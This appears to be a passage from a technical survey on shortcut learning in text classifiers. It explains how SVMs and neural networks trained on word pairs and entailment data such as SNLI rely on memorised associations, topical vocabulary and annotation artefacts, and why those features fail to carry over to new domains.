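where xⱼ is the count of word j in x, yₖ is the count of word k in y, and Wⱼₖ is the weight of that combination. This score isn't additive, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose the training data contain (flu, fever) and (fall, fracture) as positive pairs, and (flu, fracture) and (fall, fever) as negative ones. A hard-margin SVM gives the positive combinations weights of +1 and the negative ones −1, and it classifies all four pairs correctly.

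But W also comes entirely from the training pairs:

W = Σ βₛ xₛyₛᵀ

Here βₛ is the support vector's α, with a plus sign for a positive pair and a minus sign for a negative one. The matrix xₛyₛᵀ has entries above zero only for word combinations that occur in that training pair, so a combination that occurs in no training pair has a weight of zero. The classifier trained on the four pairs above therefore scores (influenza, fever), (burn, blister) and (burn, fever) at 0. It has stored that flu goes with fever, which is concept association in the strict sense, a link between two particular concepts that has nothing to do with why one implies the other.

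Features that combine a word from one text with a word from the other transfer worse than single words, as bigrams do, because both words have to occur in the new domain. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million such combinations.

Pahikkala and colleagues proved a similar limit for every learning algorithm that has no information about the items beyond their identities. On average, it can't predict interactions better than chance if a member of the pair is new. For example, if "perjury" and "blister" are both absent from the training data, exchanging them leaves that data unchanged, so an algorithm that always gives the same result for the same data must give (perjury, conviction) and (blister, conviction) the same score. To distinguish the pairs, it needs some description of the items, which the paper calls side information.

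Word vectors provide such a description. If the classifier joins vectors instead of word identities, each comparison with a training pair becomes (x·xₛ)(y·yₛ). This is called the Kronecker product kernel, which *Scalable Pairwise Kernel Learning with Stochastic Vec Trick* (2026) describes as the simplest kernel that models actual interactions. It can also score pairs in which both items are new. The vector of "influenza" is presumably close to that of "flu", so (influenza, fever) now gets a high score. The pair (perjury, conviction) benefits much less, because neither word is much like any in the training pairs. Viljanen and colleagues report that across a wide range of studies, pairs of two familiar items were usually the easiest to predict, and pairs of two new items tended to be very hard. A move from medicine to law is close to the case of two new items.

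### What a polynomial kernel can represent

Levy and colleagues remark that polynomial kernels also lack x·y and so have the same flaw as linear ones. This is true of the kernel's formula, but not of the functions that an SVM can build with it. For joined vectors, a standard quadratic kernel is

(x·xₛ + y·yₛ + 1)²

Multiplying this out gives several terms, one of which is 2(x·xₛ)(y·yₛ). Summed over the support vectors, this term has the form xᵀWy, like the word-pair score in the previous section. If W is the identity matrix, xᵀWy is x·y. An SVM with a quadratic kernel can therefore represent the similarity between the two words, and the additivity proof doesn't apply to it.

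Training may not find this W. Each training pair contributes a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The identity matrix for 500-dimensional vectors has rank 500, so at least 500 training pairs have to contribute to it. The vectors of their first words must also span the whole space, and so must the vectors of their second words. If no training word's vector has a component in some direction, W is zero in that direction, and similarity along it adds nothing to the score.

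When the features are word identities, a classifier has no learned weight for words absent from its training data. It could learn from medical pairs that "cancer" in both statements is a sign of support, and learn the same for "smoking" and "infection". It would still give no weight to "perjury" appearing in both statements, because these features let it learn which repeated words matter but not the general rule that repetition matters.

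The features must be able to represent the relation, but that is not enough, because training also penalises large weights. With 500-dimensional vectors, computing x·y from word-pair features takes an identity matrix of weights, which adds 500 to the sum of squared weights. A single feature equal to x·y would add only 1 for the same effect. If a few memorised associations fit the training pairs with a smaller sum of squared weights than the identity matrix, the SVM will learn those associations instead.

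The quadratic kernels probably had the same problem in practice, since they were among the classifiers that produced the 0.935 line. But that line combines all the classifiers, so it doesn't show how the quadratic ones did separately.

Neural networks can also represent interactions. In *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations*, Shwartz and Dagan (2016) compared a linear SVM on joined word vectors with a network that had one hidden layer. One of their datasets, ROOT09, deliberately includes mismatched negatives such as (apple, animal) and (cat, fruit). On this dataset, the hidden layer raised F1 for hypernyms from 0.25 to 0.45, but the network still often chose the label most frequent for one of the two words.

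### Replies to the criticism

Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, accepted that a linear classifier can't represent the relation, but doubted that such a classifier only memorises words. They trained one on joined vectors and looked for the words and contexts closest to its weights for the candidate hypernym. Few of the closest words came from the training pairs. Most of the closest contexts were fragments of Hearst patterns, phrases like "animals such as cats" which Marti Hearst proposed in 1992 as evidence of hypernymy. The weights therefore captured something category words share across many subjects, which is closer to a general cue than to a domain cue. This helps explain why such classifiers did better than pure memorisation would allow. But the cue is still a property of one word, so a classifier can't use it to distinguish (cat, animal) from (sofa, animal).

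Their own model added the missing comparison between the two words by giving a nonlinear SVM four numbers: the words' similarity, how strongly each matched the pattern detector, and the difference between those two matches. It then removed the detected pattern from the vectors and repeated the process to find more patterns. With no words shared between training and test pairs, F1 rose from 0.794 to 0.901 on the Baroni data. The gains were much smaller on BLESS (0.612 to 0.631), Medical (0.218 to 0.260), and a version of the Turney data (0.693 to 0.697).

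Another reply is that the training data were at fault because they contained too few informative negatives. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) trained classifiers on the difference between word vectors for nine relations, including hypernymy, part–whole and past tense. A linear SVM that only had to choose among the nine reached an average F1 of 0.97. When they then trained a separate classifier for each relation and added random word pairs to the test, precision for the part–whole relation was only 0.13.

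Retraining with two kinds of artificial negatives largely fixed this. One kind reversed the order of a true pair, and the other replaced its second word with the second word of another pair in the same relation. Precision for part-whole pairs rose to 0.95, while recall fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For collective nouns such as (herd, horses), precision rose from 0.43 to 0.97, but recall fell from 0.74 to 0.41. Precision also improved when the training and test words were completely different, again with much lower recall.

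These classifiers used a Gaussian kernel, which matters because an additive classifier can't fit mismatched negatives, whatever its weights. The test was probably also easier than the one Levy and colleagues set. Vylomova and colleagues drew the words at random from Wikipedia instead of recombining true pairs, so many of the pairs probably contained a word that didn't suit its slot. Some did resemble (banana, animal). Before the retraining, one classifier accepted (have, works) as a verb and its third-person form, although the two words are forms of different verbs.

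Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg suspected that the lexical split had hurt classifiers partly by leaving them too few examples. When they made a split that discarded only about 30% of the pairs and used roughly 90% of the rest for training, performance no longer fell sharply. A classifier that had learned from "device", for instance, could recognise "appliance" as another likely category word because the two words have similar vectors.

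When 139 mismatched pairs such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon) were added to an ordinary BLESS test, the best trained classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the 100 highest-ranked pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The score of the best untrained measure, which directly compares the contexts of the two words, rose from 0.818 to 0.882. So a classifier that scores well on a lexical split can generalise to new words, but it may still be generalising a property of one word rather than the relation between the two.

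The most promising response is to use text that mentions both words. Levy and colleagues had noticed that ordinary word vectors break up a phrase like "animals such as cats". The vector for "animal" records that "such" comes next, and the vector for "cat" records that "such" came two words earlier, but neither records that the two words occurred in the same phrase. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016) collected the grammatical paths that connect two words wherever they occur together in Wikipedia, and used a neural network to turn these paths into features. On a random split, paths alone scored an F1 of 0.761, joined word vectors scored 0.746, and the two combined scored 0.901. On a lexical split, these scores fell to 0.660, 0.637 and 0.700.

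One objection to a lexical split is that it is stricter than most applications require. A system usually meets new pairs in which it has already seen at least one of the words, so knowing that "animal" is often a hypernym helps. This argument is reasonable for extending a dictionary of general English, but less persuasive for a classifier that moves from medicine to law, where many of the important words are new.

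Shwartz and Dagan's ROOT09 results suggest that paths capture the relation and not just properties of single words. A classifier that used only paths scored an F1 of 0.66 for hypernyms, compared with 0.25 for the linear SVM on word vectors. They also examined 562 pairs that their combined model labelled correctly and the network without paths did not. In 72% of these pairs, the network's error came from relying on the most frequent label of a single word. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) found that methods based on Hearst patterns, which use the text connecting two words, detected hypernyms substantially better than methods that check whether one word's contexts include the other's.

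This method only works when both words occur together somewhere. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan kept only pairs connected by at least two different paths, so their scores don't cover pairs without such evidence. This restriction is manageable for "cat" and "animal", which appear together in many sentences. But two whole statements from a court judgment will seldom appear together in any other document, so usually the only text connecting them is what the judge wrote between them.

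## Why training favours domain vocabulary even when a general cue is available

Sometimes the judge wrote "therefore" between two statements. This word is close to a general cue, because it signals an inference in law, medicine and most other subjects, and a linear SVM can give it a weight, as it can any other n-gram. But "therefore" always occurs alongside topical words, so training spreads the weight across "therefore" and those words.

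### How topical words dilute a general cue

Suppose the positive training text contains "therefore" and k topical words, and the negative text contains k other topical words. A hard-margin SVM minimises the sum of squared weights while keeping the two texts' scores at least 2 apart, so it spreads that gap equally across the 2k + 1 words that differ between them. Each word in the positive text gets a weight of 2/(2k + 1), each word in the negative text gets −2/(2k + 1), and the bias is −1/(2k + 1).

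In a new domain, a text whose only familiar word is "therefore" scores 2/(2k + 1) − 1/(2k + 1) = 1/(2k + 1). Adding one topical word from the negative text lowers the score to −1/(2k + 1) and reverses the decision.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of "therefore" and of each positive topical word | 0.667 | 0.095 |
| Bias | −0.333 | −0.048 |
| Score of a text with only "therefore" | +0.333 | +0.048 |
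| The same text with one negative topical word | −0.333 | −0.048 |
| Share of the gap due to "therefore" | 33% | 5% |

The SVM could have relied on "therefore" alone, with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1. That would classify both training texts correctly and ignore the topic. But the squared weights would then add up to 4, compared with 0.19 for the diluted solution when k = 10.

More training data helps only if the topics vary. Extra copies of the same two texts do not change the weights. If there are instead m positive and m negative texts, each with k topical words that occur in no other text, the weight of "therefore" becomes 2m/(m + 2k), while the weight of each topical word has magnitude 2/(m + 2k). With k = 10 and m = 100, these are 1.67 and 0.017, so a single topical word has little effect. Training on a single domain is closer to training on copies of the same two texts, because the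 domain's topical words keep recurring.

Topical words can outweigh a general cue even if each is unreliable, as long as there are many of them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved this for a general cue that is always right and many independent domain cues that are each right somewhat more than half the time. By their formula, 10,000 domain cues that are each right 60% of the time get a combined weight (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) at least about ten times that of the general cue. They also tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding faint pixels that each matched the label in only 55% or 60% of the training images. When all of these pixels matched the wrong label in the test images, their neural network's accuracy fell to zero.

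*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes many failures of deep learning to "shortcut learning" and notes related problems in comparative psychology and education. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines a shortcut as a predictor's reliance on a spurious feature, meaning one that adds information beyond the core feature during training but not once the predictor is in use.

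This definition suits datasets where no single connective marks every support pair and topical words help identify the unmarked ones. It doesn't cover the example with "therefore", which identifies the positive text perfectly, so the topical words add no information. The SVM still gives them most of the weight, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the remaining causes by studying tasks that a linear classifier ought to find easy. They made five assumptions:

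- The general cues determine the label perfectly in every domain.
- The distribution of the general cues is the same in every domain.
- Among examples with the same label, the domain cue is independent of the general cues.
- The domain cue takes only two values in training, +B and −B.
- The two kinds of cue occupy separate positions in the vector, so the classifier could ignore the domain cue by giving it a weight of zero.

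In the simplest case, with one general cue and one domain cue, a hard-margin SVM ignores the domain cue, even if that cue agrees with the label in 99% of the training examples. The margin depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are, so a few exceptions count as much as thousands of examples that fit the pattern.

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that max-margin classifiers rely on domain cues in more realistic data because fitting many examples with general cues alone requires larger weights than fitting a few. In a small text example, ten support texts each contain a different connective, such as "therefore", "hence" or "because", and nine of them also contain "patient". The classifier has features only for these eleven words, and the texts without support contain none of them.

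A classifier that used only the connectives would need a weight of 2 for each and a bias of −1, and its squared weights would add up to 40. The hard-margin SVM gives "patient" a weight of 1.8, the connective in the tenth text a weight of 2, and the other nine connectives 0.2 each, which brings the sum down to 7.6. A legal text with one of those nine connectives would score 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the classifier would find no support, even though every connective always indicated support in training. A text with "patient" but no connective would score +0.8 and be classified as support.

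Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in required weights "geometric skew". Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the smallest weight vector that classifies all the training examples using only general cues. Let ‖w_min‖ be the corresponding size for just the minority, meaning the examples in which the domain cue points to the wrong label. For B = 1, and leaving out some small terms, they proved that the weight of the domain cue, w_sp, satisfies

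1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1

If the minority requires 1% of the weight that the full set does, w_sp is at least 0.8. Flipping the domain cue then lowers a positive example's score from 1 to −0.6 or lower, so the classifier gets it wrong. If the minority requires 90% of the full set's weight, w_sp is at most 0.11.

The argument depends on the claim that larger training sets require larger weights, which Nagarajan and colleagues observed in their data but did not prove. They suspect that larger sets contain more rare and difficult examples. The same could well be true of text, since a larger collection of arguments would contain more ways of expressing an inference, but their experiments didn't include text.

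Their experiment closest to an n-gram SVM trained a linear classifier to predict obesity level from a table of people's habits and physical measurements. In the original data, public transport use was hardly correlated with obesity, and a max-margin classifier labelled every test example correctly. They then drew a biased training set of 591 people in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 and disagreed for 10. A classifier trained on this set was 99.5% accurate on test examples where public transport use agreed with the label and 57.2% accurate where it disagreed.

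*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) reports a similar failure in a linear model that had a perfect feature available. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model did no better than chance on the test examples. It used the shortcut wherever the shortcut worked and overfitted the remaining training examples. The paper attributes this to training's tendency towards max-margin solutions. An n-gram classifier can probably overfit exceptions in the same way, since many texts contain a few words rare enough to identify them.

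### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found another cause in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error. In the simple task with one cue of each kind, the domain cue's weight should eventually become negligible compared with the general cue's, but this takes so long that training usually stops first.

The trouble starts with the first step, which moves each weight according to how often its feature agrees with the label. If the domain cue agrees in a share p of the examples, its weight moves in proportion to (2p − 1)B. Later steps could correct this, but they shrink as the errors shrink. For B = 1 and an exponential measure of error, the domain cue's weight divided by the general cue's weight after training time t is

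(G − H) / (G + H)

where G = ln(1 + 2pt) and H = ln(1 + 2t − 2pt). With p = 0.9, the domain cue has 46% of the general cue's weight at t = 10, 17% at t = 1,000 and still 8% at t = 1,000,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues separated this "statistical skew" from geometric skew by duplicating training examples, which changes their frequency but not their position. They made two versions of each of 30,000 digit images, one with an added domain cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They then added copies of the images with agreeing cues until these outnumbered the others ten to one. A neural network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the domain cue than one trained on the balanced set.

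A hard-margin SVM solved exactly has no statistical skew, because duplicates don't change its solution. A soft-margin SVM can have a very similar skew. If there are equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and C is so small that every example falls short of the margin, then every αᵢ equals C and the weights are C Σ yᵢxᵢ. These weights point in the same direction as the first step of gradient descent. In the two-cue task with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the domain cue would get 80% of the general cue's weight.

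Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that geometric and statistical skew probably account for every failure of a linear classifier in their easy tasks. They don't claim this for real data, and text breaks several of their assumptions. Support pairs often contain no connective, so even the best possible classifier for the training domain would use topical words to improve its accuracy there.

### The effect of penalising large weights

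In more recent theory, the penalty on large weights directly affects how much a model relies on spurious features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. In their model, the label depends only on the core features and noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core features but add no information about the label once the core features are known. To measure reliance on the spurious features, they replaced an example's core features with unrelated ones and checked how well the prediction still tracked the original label.

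With no penalty and more training examples than features, this reliance is zero on average. Adding a penalty λ on squared weights creates it. For example, a core feature and a spurious feature might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them and a label equal to the core feature. With unlimited data and λ = 0, the weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.725 and 0.225, and with λ = 1 they are 0.373 and 0.282. Splitting the weight between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares, as it does with "therefore" and the topical words. A very large penalty removes the reliance, but only because it pushes all predictions towards zero.

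Bombari and Mondelli also proved, under certain conditions on the data, that the penalty with the lowest in-domain error lies in a range where reliance on domain cues is positive and increases with the penalty. So a researcher who chooses the penalty by testing on more text from the same domain would choose a classifier that relies on those cues. These results assume squared error and normally distributed data, so they don't apply directly to an SVM with word counts. But an SVM always penalizes large weights, and n-gram classifiers often have more features than training texts, so the reassuring result for λ = 0 is little help.

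Their analysis also suggests why topics are such effective shortcuts. Reliance on spurious features increased when those features varied together, so that a few patterns accounted for most of their variation. Topical vocabulary plausibly behaves like this, since "tumour", "biopsy" and "chemotherapy" tend to occur in the same texts, while a connective can occur with any subject.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows theoretically that the problem also arises in neural networks. It considers labels that follow the exclusive-or rule, the chessboard pattern that additive scores can't represent but a network with one hidden layer can. When the training data also contain a simple linear shortcut, the shortcut competes with the exclusive-or signal and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut always dominates when its correlation with the label is as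 strong as possible.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a network learns the spurious feature faster early in training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature appears with its usual label. If α is 0.9, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. The factor 2α − 1 has the same form as the 2p − 1 in the first step of gradient descent.

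### How data collection creates domain cues

All of these mechanisms need a topical word that correlates with the label. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show how easily people create such correlations when they build a dataset. They define a "competency problem" as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, so all the information is in how words combine. With two equally common labels, each label would be correct in exactly half the examples that contain a given word.

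Their model of bias is simple. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source, but whenever a certain word appears with the negative label, they discard the example with probability r and draw another. Among the examples with that word, the share with the positive label is then

1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.2, the share is 0.556 instead of 0.5, and if r is 0.5, it is 0.667. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the result resembles the effect of many known biases, such as instructions that prompt annotators to use particular words, though they don't suggest that people actually work this way. Employing more annotators helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but it doesn't remove a bias they share.

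To detect the correlations, they use a standard test for a proportion:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of support and non-support pairs, and "cancer" occurs in 400 texts, 260 of them support. Then p̂ is 0.65, p₀ is 0.5, and z = 0.15/0.025 = 6. If the word occurred in only 100 texts with the same proportion of support, z would be 3.

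Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words at once, so to avoid false alarms they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. By that standard, the 400 texts show a bias but the 100 texts don't. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. With r = 0.2, the expected z rises from 1.1 after 100 occurrences to 11.1 after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, in which earlier researchers had already found such annotation artefacts. Many more words failed the test than previous methods had suggested. Some were very common words with only a slight bias, and "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label. These slight biases also affected a pretrained language model trained on SNLI. When the input was a single word, words with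 a high z for a label raised that label's predicted probability by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than words with a low z. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show exactly how the model treats these words in a sentence.

### When is an association an error?

Gardner and colleagues conclude that in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This seems too strict. Flu causes fever, so a classifier that associates the two has learned a medical fact. A doctor would use the same fact, and speakers often rely on it as an unstated premise. Gardner and colleagues concede part of this point for film reviews. Treating "amazing" as a sign of praise makes sense if the aim is to sort reviews accurately, and is a problem only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how people express praise.

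In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) separates two questions that the strict definition treats as one. The first is whether a word is informative, meaning that its presence changes the probability of a label. The second is whether the label is invariant to the word, meaning that replacing the word would leave the correct label unchanged.

He illustrates the difference with restaurant reviews such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict sentiment, but changing it to "sushi" in any one sentence leaves the sentiment the same. This is a spurious correlation in the ordinary sense, and it would mislead a classifier applied to reviews from a town with better sushi.

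A word can also be uninformative even though the label depends on it. Suppose half the positive reviews use "is delicious" and the other half "isn't disappointing", while the negative reviews are split evenly between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Each of these words now occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the z-test finds nothing. Yet changing "is" to "isn't" reverses the label every time. (This is the chessboard pattern again, so a linear classifier with single-word features can't learn it.)

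Eisenstein shows that the words in his small grammar are all uninformative only when these proportions balance exactly, which would almost never happen in real language. In a large enough dataset, the z-test will therefore flag both "pizza" and "delicious", and only knowledge of the task can show which of them is the problem. He argues that the correlations worth removing are those where a word helps predict the label but changing the word wouldn't change the correct label. These correlations are also less likely to hold elsewhere, because how often people praise pizza changes more easily than what "delicious" means.

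*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on many of the features researchers call spurious, such as negation, although they don't determine it alone. Neither of the two principles is right for these features, because the label should not be invariant to them and there is no reason to expect them to be uninformative.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two tests for classifiers. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks whether the prediction also reverses. A learned association counts as an error if it makes the classifier fail either test.

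By this standard, a weight on "fever" alone is an error even within medicine. "She has flu" supports "she probably has a fever" and "she has a broken wrist" doesn't, but the weight adds the same amount to both scores. A feature for the combination of "flu" and "fever" does better, because it is absent from the pair about the wrist. But it is also present when "she has flu" is paired with "she doesn't have a fever", which it counts against. The link between flu and fever is real, but the classifier misapplies it because the feature records only that both words are present.

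An association can also be correct without helping in a new domain. Suppose every support pair in a medical dataset rests on a real medical link, such as flu and fever or smoking and cancer. Training could fit most of the pairs with features for these links and put only a small weight on "therefore". The classifier would then have little except that small weight to use on a court judgment.

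## What n-gram classifiers learn from entailment and argument data

Real datasets show which associations a classifier learns from examples that weren't designed to illustrate a point. The best-studied is SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which Gardner and colleagues found so many biased words. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked them to write three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise and each new one a hypothesis, labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction respectively. The three labels are almost equally common among the 570,152 pairs, so guessing is right about a third of the time.

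### Word combinations in photo captions

Bowman and colleagues trained a linear classifier with six kinds of feature. Three of them ignore which words occur:

- how closely the hypothesis repeats the premise's sequences of one to four words (the BLEU score)
- the difference in length between the two sentences
- the number and share of words that the sentences have in common, overall and for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

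The other three record particular words:

- each word and bigram in the hypothesis
- each combination of a premise word and a hypothesis word with the same part of speech
- each combination of a premise bigram and a hypothesis bigram whose second words have the same part of speech

Because of the combinations, this classifier isn't limited to an additive score. The table gives its accuracy in percent, along with results on SICK, a smaller dataset with 4,500 training pairs and some sentences generated by rule.

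| Features | SNLI, training pairs | SNLI, test pairs | SICK, training pairs | SICK, test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 99.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 77.8 |
| Without bigram combinations | 93.1 | 71.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 |
| Without any word identities | 49.4 | 50.4 | 69.9 | 69.6 |

Features recording which words occur raised test accuracy by 27.8 points on SNLI but only 8.2 on SICK. With these features, the classifier fit nearly every SNLI training pair, but its accuracy was 21.5 points lower on the test pairs. Many of its weights must therefore have been useful only for the pairs it trained on. The weights that helped with new pairs could still be specific to photo captions, because the test pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

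With only 100 training pairs, the classifier with word combinations already did better than the one without word identities. Its largest weights suggest that some of the associations it learned were specific to photo captions. They included "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, and "a banana" with "person eating". As Bowman and colleagues point out, most of the photographed scenes are outdoors, so someone playing in these captions is probably outside. The same inference would probably be wrong for a medical note about a child playing in the ward.

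The classifier also made mistakes within its own domain, which show how little it had learned about entailment. Given a caption in which a German shepherd bites a man, it accepted the hypothesis "A man bit a dog". It treated pairs such as "sprinter" and "runner" as unrelated, although they were common in the training data. The neural networks in the same experiments made the same mistakes.

Of their models, Bowman and colleagues tested only a neural network on a dataset it had not trained on. When trained on SNLI, it classified 46.7% of SICK's test pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% when trained on SICK. The SNLI-trained network labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, possibly because the two datasets' annotators had slightly different instructions. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect different ideas of contradiction as well as different vocabulary.

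### Guessing the label from one sentence

Entailment depends on two sentences, so a classifier that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and bigrams. They trained it on SNLI's hypotheses and labels and never gave it a premise. It labelled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

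This is a partial-input baseline, a classifier given only part of the input to test whether the label can be guessed without the relation between the two sentences. Bowman and colleagues' classifier, which used both sentences and all its word combinations, scored only 11 points higher. It could have reached most of its score with the same clues, though the result doesn't prove that it used them.

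Gururangan and colleagues also tested fastText on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other genres. With character n-grams added, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that were not. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35% on both. The clues worked almost as well in new genres, presumably because people had written all the hypotheses to the same kind of instructions. A cross-domain test can miss a shortcut if both domains were collected in the same way.

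The problem also occurs in specialist text. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) describes the same experiment on MedNLI, a clinical dataset whose annotators also wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise. FastText got 62.6% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, while choosing the same label every time would get 33.3%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), using a neural network that reads the hypothesis word by word. On SNLI it scored 69.0%, only two points more than fastText, so most of the clues to the label are in single words and bigrams. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pairs, or on development pairs for MultiNLI.

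| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | People wrote the hypotheses | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | People judged ready-made pairs | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | People judged ready-made pairs | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| ADD-1 | People judged ready-made pairs | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | People judged ready-made pairs | 56.9 | 56.9 |
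| MPE | People judged ready-made pairs | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| SPR | A program converted an older dataset | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | A program converted an older dataset | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | A program converted an older dataset | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On six of the ten datasets, the network without premises beat a baseline that always gives the same answer. Its margin was by far the largest on SNLI, at about 35 points, compared with 21 on SPR and 20 on MultiNLI. The SPR margin was that large even though a program had generated the dataset's hypotheses from templates. The network also beat the best published system on SPR, which used the premises and scored 80.6%.

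### How giveaway words arise

Poliak and colleagues looked for the words responsible by calculating p(l | w), the share of word w's occurrences that are in hypotheses with label l. This is the p̂ in Gardner and colleagues' test. If three labels are equally common, an uninformative word has a value of about 0.33 for each. The table shows some of the most skewed words in SNLI.

| Word in the hypothesis | Label | p(l \| w) | Occurrences |
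|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 0.88 | 108 |
| nobody | contradiction | 1.00 | 52 |
| cat | contradiction | 0.84 | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 0.93 | 44 |
| because | neutral | 0.83 | 23 |
| instrument | entailment | 0.90 | 20 |
| least | entailment | 0.90 | 10 |

Most of these words come from easy ways of doing the writing task. To contradict a caption about any activity, a worker can write that the person is asleep. Many of the photographs show dogs, so a worker can contradict their captions by mentioning a cat instead. For an entailed caption, a worker can replace "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "at least". For a neutral one, a worker can add a plausible detail missing from the premise, such as a person's height or a reason for what they are doing.

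Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts. The instructions may have encouraged some of them. They used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the model entailment, and Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. ("Animal" is also the kind of category word that misled the classifiers Levy and colleagues trained on word pairs.)

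Even the words that most strongly indicate a label are fairly rare, so a classifier needs a lot of them. It can also use length. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other two labels, so some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

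In argument data, "because" is an obvious sign of support, but in SNLI it counts towards neutral, since workers used it to add reasons that the premise didn't contain. It occurs only 23 times in this count, so the exact strength of its association with neutral is uncertain, but the explanation is convincing. A classifier trained on SNLI and applied to arguments would find the word often and could label supporting arguments neutral because of it. A word is a general cue only if it appears in the new domain and keeps its connection with the label there.

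Classifiers can also use bad grammar as a clue. The program that produced FN+ replaced words in a sentence with supposed paraphrases, some of them bad. It could turn "That is the way the system works" into "That is the road the system works", which the premise doesn't entail and which is also odd English. Poliak and colleagues' network had probably learned to recognise such bad grammar. They checked 200 hypotheses by hand, and among those the network had labelled correctly, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

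In SPR, by contrast, anyone can label hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" correctly without a premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that this reflects knowledge about the world and isn't strictly a mistake. But these pairs can't test whether a classifier relates a hypothesis to its premise.

### What a partial-input baseline can miss

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a classifier that sees only the hypothesis scores poorly. On SICK, the hypothesis-only network did no better than the constant answer, at 56.9%, but Bowman and colleagues' classifier reached 69.6% using only overlap and length, without word identities. The shortcut in SICK involves both sentences, so a test that removes one of them can't detect it.

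Which surface features work best also depends on the dataset. *SciNLI* (2022), which introduced a dataset of sentence pairs from scientific text, reports results for a similar classifier without the word combinations. On SICK, it scored 71.9% with overlap, length and BLEU, and 51.4% with only the words of the second sentence. On the scientific pairs, the first set of features scored 38.2%, lower than the 41.3% for the words, and all the features together reached only 47.8%. A classifier that had learned from SICK to rely on overlap would have gained little from it on the scientific pairs.

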